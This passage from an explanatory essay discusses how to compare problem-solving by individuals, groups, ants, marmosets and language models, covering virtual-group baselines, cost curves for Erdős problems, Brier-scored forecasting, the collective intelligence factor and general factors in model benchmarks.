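In the second row, the group picks at random if all five answers differ. The last row describes a trick question that most people get wrong, so voting does worse than asking one person. The team's 70% is higher than the score in every row except the first. It would also be higher than the group's score if somebody checked the answers but recognised a right one less than 84% of the time.

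The evaluator also has to calculate the baseline separately for each task. Suppose everybody can solve the same 30% of the tasks and nobody can solve the rest. Each person's average is still 0.3, but five people working separately will solve only 30% of the tasks. A team that solves 70% has then solved many tasks that none of its members could solve alone. Pooling actual results also accounts for differences between people. If one person succeeds 90% of the time and four succeed 15% of the time, the average is again 0.3, but the chance of at least one success is 95%.

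Some tasks are impossible alone, such as carrying a piano downstairs, so any success by a team is a gain. When a team is compared with people working alone, both should have the same resources. If each team member spent an hour in meetings, each person working alone should have an extra hour for the task.

The same baseline works for a language model. Five runs of one model make a virtual group of copies, and a system in which five copies exchange messages should beat that group at the same total cost. The Lean checker almost perfectly meets the condition about recognising the right answer. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra outside the official test, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved two problems every time, another problem in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each.

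A single average success rate would be very misleading here, because Astra's chance of success very probably varied between problems. It solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts at them, but solved none of 56 other problems in 172 attempts. Astra solved 3% of the problems in the official test, and if its chance were 3% on every problem, 100 runs of each would solve about 95% of them.

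Repeating a short run isn't the same as allowing a longer one, either. Astra never solved problem 1, 548 or 571 for less than $300, so we can't assume that five $300 runs would do as well on them as a single $1,500 run.

### Reporting success at several budgets

An evaluator should report success without limits, success at a fixed budget, and the curve of success against cost. No real test is without limits, so the first figure has to come from a budget so large that raising it further makes little difference, and the report should state that budget. Suppose an engineer, a team and a program attempt the same set of repairs, with these results:

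| Budget per repair | Engineer | Team | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 70% | 80% | 55% |
| $100,000 | 70% | 95% | 55% |

If the evaluator reports only the figure without limits, the team wins with 95% and the program comes last. At a fixed budget of $1,000, the engineer wins and the team comes last. The whole curve also shows that the program is the best choice at $100. A town with thousands of cheap pumps should use the program, and a town with a single large power station should hire the team. The curve is a simple production function of the kind Hanson wanted, with money as the only input.

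The Erdős results change with the budget too. Astra's two solutions in the official test cost $218 and $247, and the other four models solved nothing. If the evaluators had stopped the same runs at $200, Astra would have scored zero like the others, and at $410 it would have solved three. A model may spend differently when it is given a budget, so the scores at $200 and $410 are only estimates.

Astra solved five problems over all its attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The official test cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Most of the extra money went on attempts that failed. It added only two solved problems, because the official run had also solved problem 1, though over budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the five solutions are not a benchmark score. The set-ups and budgets varied, and the other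 models didn't get the same extra chances.

Nobody has yet measured a full cost curve for these problems, though Adamczewski and Bloom call for one. The six solutions to problem 74 give a rough idea of how it might look. They cost between $47 and $271, so a budget of $100 would have been enough for two of the attempts, $200 for four and $300 for all six.

The costs also include translating each argument into Lean, which can be harder than finding the argument. Epoch AI mentions an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. It would be unfair to compare Astra's costs with those of a mathematician who only had to write the 18 pages, because she would have much less work to do.

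According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The best model in the official test solved 3%. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced successes like these "a numerator without a denominator". We can't put the two percentages on one curve without knowing how many attempts the solutions found outside the test took and what they cost.

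## Giving the same task to people, groups, animals and machines

The solutions to Erdős's problems are hard to compare because the solvers had different budgets, tools and numbers of attempts. An evaluator can make a fairer comparison by giving every solver the same task under conditions fixed in advance. Few tasks suit very different solvers, though. An ant can't read a conjecture, for example. One exception is moving a large object through a small gap, which both ants and people can do alone or in groups.

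### Ants and people with the same awkward load

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave both ants and humans the "piano-movers" puzzle, a classic problem from robotics. The solver had to move a large T from one end of a rectangular maze to the other, through three chambers connected by two narrow slits, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). The T fits only after an indirect series of turns, so the obvious first move of pushing its long end through the first slit is wrong.

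The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, which often carry large prey home together. They worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The researchers built the same maze in different sizes to suit the species and group size, and added wheels and handles to the load that people moved.

People and ants needed different reasons to take part. People volunteered, and probably liked the idea of a competition. The researchers tricked the ants by rubbing the load with cat food (Temming, in *Ants are better team players than people [COMIC]*) and by placing the maze so that the nest lay beyond the last slit. An identical reward would have been less fair, because no single reward would make both species try. An evaluator needs evidence that each solver kept working at the problem.

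Communication was harder to equalise. Ants can signal with scent, but scent was practically useless in this puzzle, so the ants had to coordinate by feeling pushes and pulls through the load. The researchers therefore told some human groups not to speak or gesture. These people wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces, and could touch the load only by its handles, which recorded how hard each person pulled. Other groups could talk freely.

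The researchers scored each solver by whether it got the load through, how long a path the load took and how many attempts that required. The blogger Marco Giancotti quotes the paper at length and describes its charts in Giancotti, *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. The percentages for people below are his approximate readings:

| Solver | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever finished |
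| About 7 ants | About half finished eventually |
| About 80 ants | All finished, given enough tries |
| One person | About 60% finished in under 13 attempts |
| People in a silent group | About 17% finished in under 13 attempts |
| People in a talking group | About 75% finished in under 13 attempts |

The table's results for people have a limit on attempts and its results for ants don't, so we can't use it to rank 80 ants against one person. The paper does make that comparison, and finds that people did better than ants on average, with a small overlap where the best ant solvers beat the worst human ones.

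The paper also reports that silent groups of people did significantly worse than individuals, while talking groups did marginally better. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, the laboratory's own summary, instead describes the talking groups' performance as similar to that of their average member and below that of their best.

### How the headlines went wrong

Taipei Times (2025) reports that some teams of ants solved the piano movers puzzle faster than some teams of humans, but individual humans always beat individual ants. Two other articles less accurately suggest a contest that the ants won: The Times of Israel's *In real-life version of the 'piano movers puzzle,' ants won* and Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants*, subtitled "A group of ants beats a group of humans at problem solving".

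The headlines present greater improvement as better performance. Ants improved a lot in larger groups, and people did not. If one school's pass rate rises from 20% to 60% and another's falls from 90% to 80%, the first has improved more but the second still has better results. The paper's abstract is also a little too broad. It describes ants as more efficient in larger groups and humans as the opposite, which fits the silent groups much better than the talking ones.

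The ranking of the human solvers also depends on what the evaluator measures. Talking groups came first when Giancotti counted attempts, but they took considerably longer than the others because they spent tens of seconds discussing each move. They look even worse in total working time, since a group of 26 that takes ten minutes uses more than four hours of labour, compared with ten minutes for a person who takes just as long alone.

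A virtual group of people working alone is an even tougher comparison. If seven people each have a separate maze and a 60% chance of finishing in under 13 attempts, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.4⁷, or 99.8%, compared with about 75% for the talking groups. Keeping people apart would therefore work better if the load only had to be moved once and there were enough mazes for everyone.

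The same calculation makes the ants' success rates less impressive than they look. If seven ants worked separately and each had a 10% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one would finish is about 50%, the same as a small group's success rate. With eighty ants at 5% each, it is 98%. We would need to know the exact share of lone ants that finished before concluding that a group does better than its members would separately.

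The way the load moved is better evidence. When a lone ant or a small group hits a wall, it sets off in a random new direction. Eighty ants can't all change direction at once, so the load slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. The group in effect remembers which way it was going, although no individual ant does. Extra independent chances wouldn't produce this difference in method.

People lost because they agreed too quickly. The force meters showed that a few people pulled first, the load moved in the direction most of them favoured, and everybody else went along. Since the people were silent, nobody could argue for a less obvious move, so the group tried the obvious ones first, and the puzzle is designed so that those fail.

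Whether the silent condition was fair depends on the purpose of the test. It gave both species the same channel of communication, which suits a test of how well each coordinates by force alone. But ants coordinate this way every day, whereas people normally talk. A removal company, for example, would care only about the groups that could talk. Dreyer and colleagues ran both versions, so their results serve either purpose.

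### Puzzles that come in different sizes

Researchers can rarely compare a group with its members, because the two face different problems. For example, a neuron never has to do what a brain does. In their section of *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024), Korman and Feinerman, two members of the ant team, look for natural tasks that stay the same across group sizes. Birds navigate both alone and in flocks, and ants carry small items alone and large ones together. Researchers can base a puzzle on such a task and build it for one solver or for a hundred.

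They also suggest giving the puzzle several levels of difficulty. An evaluator could then measure collective ability by the hardest level that a group of each size can solve. In an invented example, one ant can solve level 1, seven ants level 2 and eighty ants level 5, while one person can solve level 8 and a silent group of people level 6. These results would show that ants do better in larger groups and people do worse in a silent group than alone, but that people still outperform ants. They also suggest rating a puzzle's difficulty by the resources needed to solve it efficiently, so that the rating doesn't depend on how other solvers did.

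A single maze can't provide such a curve, and this one also produced a floor effect. Almost no lone ants finished, so their success rate can't show whether one lone ant is better than another, or how much harder the maze would have to be before seven ants failed too. An easier maze would have shown differences among the lone ants, and a harder one might have shown differences among the large groups, all of which finished.

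Enlarging a maze can change the problem in ways the evaluator didn't intend. Doubling every dimension of a solid load makes it eight times as heavy, which is one reason for putting wheels on the human version. The largest maze may also have been harder to see, as Giancotti mentions that people standing around a big load have a limited view of the whole situation. Part of the drop in their performance could therefore come from the size of the maze rather than from working together. A single person could test this by steering the largest T with a motor while standing in the same place. If that person also did badly, working together would explain less of the drop.

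Different tasks can also depend on different parts of a group's ability. The European Union's research site CORDIS describes ants hauling a load through a field of rocks. Their collective motion helps them get over the rocks, but it would leave them stuck in dead ends if individual ants didn't use their knowledge of the way home to free the group. A colony's score on one maze may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on another kind of ground.

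### Marmosets working together and alone

In *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, Sehner, Willems and colleagues (2022) built virtual groups into the experiment, whereas we had to add them to the ant study afterwards. They tested 25 captive marmosets, small monkeys that raise their young cooperatively, in seven groups of two to four.

The monkeys had to get crickets, a favourite food, out of four kinds of device:

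1. Pull a slider.
2. Lift a box and hold it up while taking the cricket from underneath.
3. Pull a cotton plug out of a tube and turn the tube upside down.
4. Remove a stick that blocks a slider, pull the slider, and then pull up a 15-centimetre string with the cricket on the end.

Each task ran for up to ten sessions of five minutes. The researchers put out six to nine copies of the device at a time so that a dominant monkey couldn't keep the others from using one. A monkey could solve any of the tasks alone, so the researchers could compare groups with lone monkeys.

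Monkeys in real groups had 7.5 times the odds that lone monkeys had of solving a task at least once (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 26). This is a smaller difference in probability than "over seven times more likely", which is how Sehner and colleagues describe it. For example, if a lone monkey had a 50% chance, a monkey in a group would have an 88% chance, which is less than double.

They also found that real groups had 13 times the odds of opening any given device, but this result needs more care because real and virtual groups didn't have the same number of devices to open. Suppose one monkey in a family of four can always open all six devices and the others can never open any. Together they open six out of six, or 100%. Tested separately, each monkey gets its own six devices, so the virtual group opens six out of 24, or 25%. The real group's success rate would be four times as high even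 if no monkey had learned anything from another.

Comparing the real groups with the best lone monkey from each virtual group removes this problem, because both had the same number of devices. The real groups were not significantly quicker to find a first solution, but their odds of opening a device over all the sessions were 6.5 times as high. A lone monkey had enough time to keep up, since several monkeys had each eaten every cricket in under five minutes.

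The hardest task gives the clearest evidence that being in a group helped. Eight monkeys in real groups solved it a total of 51 times, while only two of the monkeys tested alone solved it, once each. Pooling the results of the monkeys tested alone cannot explain this difference.

On the first two tasks, real groups often opened everything from the fifth session on, so they had no room to improve. An evaluator who had used only these tasks would have underestimated what a group adds. *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving* similarly found that groups working on sliding puzzles over a computer network produced better solutions than the average individual on hard problems, but not on easier ones. Tasks need to be hard enough that the best solver sometimes fails and easy enough that the worst sometimes succeeds.

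The monkeys in groups also seem to have tried harder. They approached new devices sooner, though this didn't predict whether they solved them. Monkeys that hadn't yet solved a task also spent more time on it in the 30 seconds after another monkey's first success than in the 30 seconds before. Seeing another monkey get a cricket may have taught them something or convinced them that the effort was worthwhile. A lone monkey never got that encouragement, so its failures may partly reflect lower motivation. An evaluator could test this by letting lone monkeys find an open device with a cricket in it, which would show them that the reward exists without showing them how to reach it.

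The count of successes also does not show a difference in efficiency. Monkeys in groups succeeded in 740 of 3,809 attempts, or 19%, while lone monkeys succeeded in 485 of 1,730, or 28%. If every attempt took a lot of effort, the lone monkeys would look better. But part of this difference may arise because monkeys in groups kept trying the hardest task for longer, and any single attempt at that task was unlikely to succeed.

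The study recorded 5,539 attempts, but they came from only seven families of monkeys. The number of families matters more than the number of attempts, because monkeys from one family share a history and learn from each other. Each family generally did a given task either together or separately, so the contrast between 51 and two is based on just a few families on each side. One unusually clever family could account for much of the difference.

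### One scoring rule for every forecaster

Forecasting needs no physical apparatus, and people, committees, betting markets and programs can all be given identical questions, though ant colonies can't. Each forecaster answers a question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates by June?" with a probability, and the correct answer is known later.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For one forecast it is

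Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better.

Suppose Anna gives a rate cut an 80% chance and a rail strike a 30% chance. The rate cut happens and the strike doesn't. She scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, on the cut and (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09, on the strike, for an average of 0.065. Ben gives the same events 60% and 10%. He scores 0.16 and 0.01, for an average of 0.085. Anna's average is lower, so she did slightly better.

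Anna gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, she should expect a score of 0.21 if she answers 70%, 0.25 if she answers 90% to sound confident, and 0.30 if she answers 100%.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also has more than one blind baseline. *Foresight Arena* (2026) points out that someone who picks a probability at random would average about 0.33. Someone who always answers 50% gets exactly 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes. A forecaster who knows only how often such events happen can do better. If 32% of the events in a set happen, always answering 32% scores about 0.22. We should judge forecasters by how much they improve on that score.

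Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used a baseline of this kind for six Claude and Qwen language models. They collected 3,000 resolved questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gave the models nothing but the question. On questions from after the models' training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. This was 0.024 to 0.033 better than the base-rate forecast, which must therefore have scored about 0.216. We can express this as a share of the possible improvement:

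skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline score)

The Claude models had a skill of about 11% to 15%. The larger Qwen model did not significantly beat the baseline. Newer or more expensive versions of Claude were not significantly better than the others, and the differences between Claude models were smaller than the variation in each model's scores between subjects.

Li and colleagues also broke the scores down with the Murphy decomposition, which separately measures how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones and how closely her probabilities match how often the events happen. If 40 of 100 questions turn out yes, always answering 40% scores 0.24. A better forecaster divides the questions into two piles of 50, one with 35 yeses and the other with five. If she answers 70% for the first pile and 10% for the second, her sorting lowers the score to 0.15. If she sorts them just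 as well but answers 90% for the first pile, she scores 0.17. The extra 0.02 comes from overconfidence, which she could correct without learning anything more about the world.

### Comparing superforecasters, crowds and models

The ForecastBench benchmark gives people and language models the same questions, which come from prediction markets and other data sets that track world events. *Foresight Arena* reports scores from 2024, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.096 as a group, and members of the public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 by itself and 0.122 when it could see a crowd's forecast.

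The model's two scores differ because it had access to the crowd's forecast for only one of them. A model that sees this forecast can copy it, so some of the credit belongs to the crowd. The resulting score can measure "model plus crowd" as a solver, but it can't show that the model alone forecasts as well as the public. If a model's training data includes news from after an event, the model may also reproduce the outcome from that news instead of forecasting it. Li and colleagues therefore reported results separately for questions from after the training data ended.

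By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that its automated system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on 498 ForecastBench questions. The claim comes from the system's own technical report and means that the test found no clear difference, which does not show that the two are equal. The result was still a large advance on the models of 2024.

Scores from different tests are easy to misread. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives OpenAI's model o3 a score of 0.135, which is better than a human crowd's 0.149 but worse than the 0.121 of another group of people. Each human score came from an earlier study with its own questions, so if the group that scored 0.121 had easier ones, it might be no better at forecasting than the crowd. For the same reason, Claude's 0.183 in the study by Li and colleagues doesn't show that it forecasts worse than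 o3, especially as the models in that study were given only the question.

A test with more questions can detect smaller differences. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% margin of error on the average difference is then about 0.053 with 31 questions and 0.013 with 498. A test with 31 questions would probably miss the 2024 gap of 0.025 between superforecasters and the public, but one with 498 should detect it. This matters when results are split by subject. In the study that tested o3, OpenAI's 2025 models did much better than earlier ones on healthcare and biology, but that category had only 31 questions.

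### Teams of artificial agents

Dreyer and colleagues also simulated a team of ants doing the task, to find out how the real ants did it. Each virtual ant follows a few simple rules, as Giancotti describes. A newly attached ant pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is moving at the point where it holds on. The tendency to follow is stronger in larger groups.

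The simulated groups performed much like the real ones, even though no virtual ant has a map of the maze. A measure that doesn't depend on what a group is made of should therefore give both about the same score on this puzzle. The simulation also allows an evaluator to run tests that would be impossible with living ants, such as changing how long a newcomer leads, while keeping the maze and group size the same, to see how the group's success changes.

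Forecasting offers a very simple way to form a team, which is to average its members' probabilities. Suppose three models give an event chances of 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average forecast is 60%, which scores 0.16. This always works out in the same way:

score of the average forecast = average of the members' scores − variance of their forecasts

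The variance here is 0.06, and 0.22 − 0.06 is 0.16. The average forecast can never score worse than the average member, so beating the average member is not evidence of teamwork. It can easily score worse than the best member, as it does here. Three copies of a model that all give the same answer gain nothing from averaging, because the variance is zero. *Foresight Arena* lists an ensemble of 12 language models that earlier researchers could not distinguish from human forecasters on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With only 31 questions, the researchers could have missed a sizeable gap.

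Copies of a model that exchange messages should again have to beat separate runs at the same total cost. They should also have to beat one longer run. Here is how such a test might turn out, with invented figures:

| Set-up | Cost per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the model | $1 | 0.200 |
| Average of five separate runs | $5 | 0.185 |
| Five copies that discuss the question | $5 | 0.180 |
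| One run with five times as much research | $5 | 0.170 |

Most of the 10% improvement between the first and third rows would come from averaging, but a developer who compared only those rows could credit all of it to teamwork. Spending the same money on one longer run would improve the score more than averaging or teamwork.

Discussion can also make a team's forecast worse. If one copy states a forecast early and the others move towards it, averaging their forecasts cancels less of their error. The evaluator can detect this by having every member record a probability before seeing anyone else's. If the average of those private forecasts scores better than the team's final answer, the team would have done better without the discussion.

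## Applying IQ-style testing to groups and machines

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some psychologists have asked whether the same is true of groups. As in IQ testing, they give many groups the same varied set of tasks and look for a common factor in the results. They call this the collective intelligence factor, or c.

### A common factor in group results

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) was the first such study and involved 699 people. In its first part, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved pattern puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. Each group then played checkers against a computer, so that the researchers could test whether the collective intelligence factor, c, predicted performance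 on a new task.

The correlations between the five group tasks averaged 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the next for 18%. If every correlation were 0.28, the first factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%. With five unrelated tasks it would account for 20% in theory, but chance correlations in a small sample raise that share. Woolley and colleagues used random data to set a threshold, which works out at about 28% for five tasks, well below the observed 43%.

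The second part had 152 groups of two to five people, some of which did ten tasks. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 20%. This time the later task was to design and build a model house, garage and pool with limited materials and strict building rules.

In both parts c predicted the later task better than the members' own intelligence scores did. The figures are correlations with the later task:

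| Predictor | Checkers | Building design |
|---|---|---|
| The group's c | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Members' average intelligence score | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The lead is large for checkers. For the building task, sampling error could easily produce the gap between 0.28 and 0.18 with 152 groups. When Woolley and colleagues put both predictors into one calculation and allowed for group size, c's lead was much larger.

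They also found that, over both parts, c correlated only weakly with the members' intelligence (0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the best member's). It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also had a higher c, apparently because the women were better at reading emotions. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict c.

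Members' intelligence may matter as much in groups as it does for people working alone, even though its correlation with results is lower. When 63 people did the building task alone, their intelligence scores correlated with their results at 0.33. For groups, the correlation between members' average score and the group's result was 0.18. Some drop is expected because the averages of random groups vary less than individual scores do. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of random groups of three have one of 15/√3, or 8.7. If an IQ point helps a group exactly as much as it helps a person, and everything else varies as much as before, averaging alone would lower the correlation from 0.33 to about 0.20, which is close to the 0.18 found for groups.

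### Whether one factor explains enough

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for c was weak. Their main objection was that c explains little of the variance in many of the tasks.

The square of a task's loading is the share of the variance in that task's scores that the factor explains. *g versus c* lists the loadings from the 2010 study. In the first part of the study, the pattern puzzles had a loading of 0.73 and brainstorming had one of 0.32, so c explained 53% of the variance between groups on the puzzles but only 10% on brainstorming. In the second part, moral reasoning had a loading of 0.11, so c explained only 1%. An employer who knew a group's c could predict something about how it would do on puzzles but almost nothing about its moral judgements.

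On average, c explained about 30% of the variance in each task across eight samples. Some statisticians want at least 50% before they trust a factor, but that rule would also exclude some respectable IQ tests. *g versus c* gives the example of a four-part test of individual intelligence, taken by 85 people, in which the general factor also explained only 30%.

Crede and Howardson also objected that even the modest correlations between tasks might be inflated. One possible cause is that some groups didn't try. Suppose 40 groups do two tasks that require unrelated abilities, and scores on each task would have a standard deviation of 10 if every group tried. If four of the groups are bored and score 20 points lower on both tasks than they otherwise would, the correlation between the tasks is about 0.26, close to the average of 0.28 in the first part of the 2010 study.

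Another possible cause is that the same members do every task. If the cleverest person in each group solves everything, the group's results will correlate because that person's results do. The factor would then be the g of individuals.

Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data don't support either explanation, and that their critics had misread how strongly the factor relates to the tasks. They agreed with Crede and Howardson that the tests need improving. The 2010 finding that motivation didn't predict c is some evidence against the boredom explanation.

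### Replications and who ran them

By November 2019, researchers had tested for c in 19 samples totalling 1,359 groups. According to *g versus c*, every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors succeeded, while every other attempt failed at least in part. Seven of the 19 samples were independent.

The replications described as "failed" had very different results. Bates and Gupta tested three samples of 26 to 40 groups and found positive correlations between all their tasks. In one sample, the first factor accounted for about 50% of the variance, more than in the original study. They doubted only that c was new, because they thought it reflected the members' intelligence. Their tasks included word and pattern tests that already measure g well in individuals, which makes this outcome more likely.

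Barlow and Dennis, by contrast, found no useful factor. They tested 86 groups that worked together online on three tasks. The first factor accounted for 42% of the variance, close to Woolley and colleagues' 43%, but this is weaker evidence because with only three tasks the first factor must account for at least a third, even if the tasks are unrelated. If the tasks are all equally correlated, 42% implies an average correlation of only 0.13 for three tasks, while 43% implies 0.29 for five. Their factor also failed to predict performance on a fourth, more complex task. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* explains these results by arguing that group performance depends more on what the task requires and how the members communicate than on how intelligent they are.

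Most of the studies were too small to detect a correlation of 0.30 reliably. That takes about 84 groups, and only six of the 19 samples had that many. Finding no correlation in 30 groups is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

*g versus c* also pooled the studies that used c to predict a later task, such as a student presentation or a team's learning in a video game. The average correlation was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40, so c accounted for about 7% of the differences in performance between groups. All but one of these studies came from Woolley and her colleagues. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06, but three earlier reviews of group performance had put that correlation at 0.28 on average. The comparison between c and IQ therefore depends on which studies the IQ figure comes from.

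*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a larger analysis, combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, c. How the members worked together predicted c best, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group. The analysis answers the complaint about small samples but does less to address the one about independence, since Woolley and Malone were among the researchers.

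Even supporters still disagree about the number of factors. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, a preprint with the same numbers of studies, people and groups, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that three factors under a general one fit the data better than the alternatives they tried. They identify the three as collective memory, attention and reasoning. The pattern was clearest in established groups, whose members had had time to learn who knows what. *High-performing teams* summarises work by another team, which found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, and several for tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflicting interests.

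Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks in the battery. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* describes her team's current approach, which covers four kinds of work: producing ideas, choosing an answer, settling conflicting interests and carrying out a coordinated action. In one task, each member secretly picks a number, and the payoff depends on that choice and on the lowest number anyone picked. Members do best if they all trust each other enough to pick 5. The tasks also vary in how much members depend on each other, and more of them are now non-verbal, because tests that rely on English could underestimate groups with many non-native speakers.

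A test battery like this is much broader than an IQ test, but some of its scores are less firm because they depend on other groups' answers. For example, a brainstorming group gets credit for creativity when few other groups have had the same idea. If a group suggests using a brick as a doorstop and a thousand new groups suggest it years later, the first group's score falls even though its answer hasn't changed.

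### Why the items mislead for machines

IQ items were written for people, so they mean much less when a machine answers them than when a group of people does. The Perl program that beat the average human IQ score could handle only a few question formats, so its score was a poor guide to what it could do.

*A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a study in which researchers predicted people's intelligence from what they had "liked" on a social network. The predictions correlated with measured intelligence at 0.39, and liking curly fries was one of the best signs of high intelligence. The method more or less worked for the people in the study, but making a program click "like" on curly fries would not make it more intelligent.

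Solving an IQ item takes some reasoning or knowledge, so it is a far better indicator of ability than liking curly fries. But it indicates a person's wider ability only because people who solve such items also tend to do well at other tasks, and an evaluator can't assume the same of a program.

Hernández-Orallo adds that programs can be built to fool such estimates by piecing together bits of behaviour copied from intelligent people, or by asking a person what to do. Some programs had already passed the distorted-letter puzzles on websites by forwarding them to human helpers. The evaluator then credited the program alone for what it and a person had done together.

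### A general factor in model scores

Evaluators could instead treat machines as their own population, as Ilić and Gignac did in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, tended to have higher general scores, though the benefit shrank as models grew.

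The models in that study are now outdated, but the pattern has lasted. The Epoch Capabilities Index describes each model with a single number and still fits results from dozens of benchmarks reasonably well. In 2025 Epoch AI also found a second dimension in its benchmark scores, which it jokingly named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. They were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

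A general factor across models does not necessarily mean that they share a general ability. Suppose 12 tests each measure a different, unrelated skill, but spending more on training improves all 12 skills. If differences in spending produce a standard deviation of 2 in the scores on each test, and all other differences produce a standard deviation of 1, any two tests will correlate at 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The first factor will then account for (1 + 11 × 0.8) / 12, or 82%, of the variance. Among models that cost the same to train, the tests would be uncorrelated and there would be no general factor.

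Schoolchildren show the same effect. In a mixed group of children aged six to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. IQ tests avoid this by comparing each child only with others of the same age. The equivalent for language models would be to compare only models of similar size with similar amounts of training. A leaderboard that mixes small old models with large new ones doesn't control for these differences.

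Leaderboards also contain many modified versions of the same few original models. If 50 versions of a strong model and 50 of a weak one take the same tests, every test will separate the two families, and the tests will correlate strongly. These 100 models provide little more information about general ability than a comparison between two.

Still, larger models may develop some general skill, such as keeping track of a long argument, that helps with everything. Correlations alone can't show whether they do, but an experiment could. Developers could give two copies of a model the same amount of further training, one on mathematics and the other on random text, and then test both on law and medicine. If the copy trained on mathematics improves more on those tests, the skills have something in common that extra training alone doesn't explain.

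### Intelligence and achievement

Gignac and Szodorai (2024) argue in *Defining intelligence* that even a real common ability might not deserve to be called intelligence. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought. Their definition of artificial intelligence is the same, except that computation replaces perception and thought.

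"Maximal" refers to the best people can do rather than what they usually do. Gignac and Szodorai mention that people's intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much intellectual activity they typically engage in. "Novel" excludes problems the solver has practised, because success at those is achievement or, at a high level, expertise. A proper test therefore has tasks the solver has never met, the same instructions for everyone and objective criteria for marking the answers. A group's moral judgements would fit poorly in an intelligence test because they are hard to mark against such criteria.

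Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence. The reason is that a language model's training data may include a published test, its answers and several discussions of both.

An evaluator can estimate how much this matters by writing new problems. Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 published problems but only 50 out of 100 new ones of the same difficulty. If it always solves problems it has memorized and solves half of the rest, it must have memorized 60 of the published problems and solved 20 of the other 40. The 50% score is the better measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

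Gignac and Szodorai think the Legg–Hutter definition is close to theirs but fault it for not requiring that goals be novel. Leaving novelty out is an advantage when measuring goal-attainment ability, which counts a solver's existing knowledge as part of the solver. Novelty is also hard to establish across very different solvers, because the same maze may be new to a person, familiar to a program from its training data, and similar to what an ant colony's ancestors encountered for millions of years. Gignac and Szodorai's definition also has one version for people and another for machines, but none for colonies. Their distinction between novel and familiar tasks is most useful for reporting results, since an evaluator can report success on each kind separately and let readers decide which matters.

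### A human list of abilities as a test for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people in all areas. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors proposed a way to measure it numerically. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

To decide what such an adult can do, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, probably the most widely accepted account of how human mental abilities fit together. It places g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow skills below those. Psychologists built it from factor analyses of hundreds of sets of human test results.

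Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad areas from this tradition and gave each of them 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning on the spot
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

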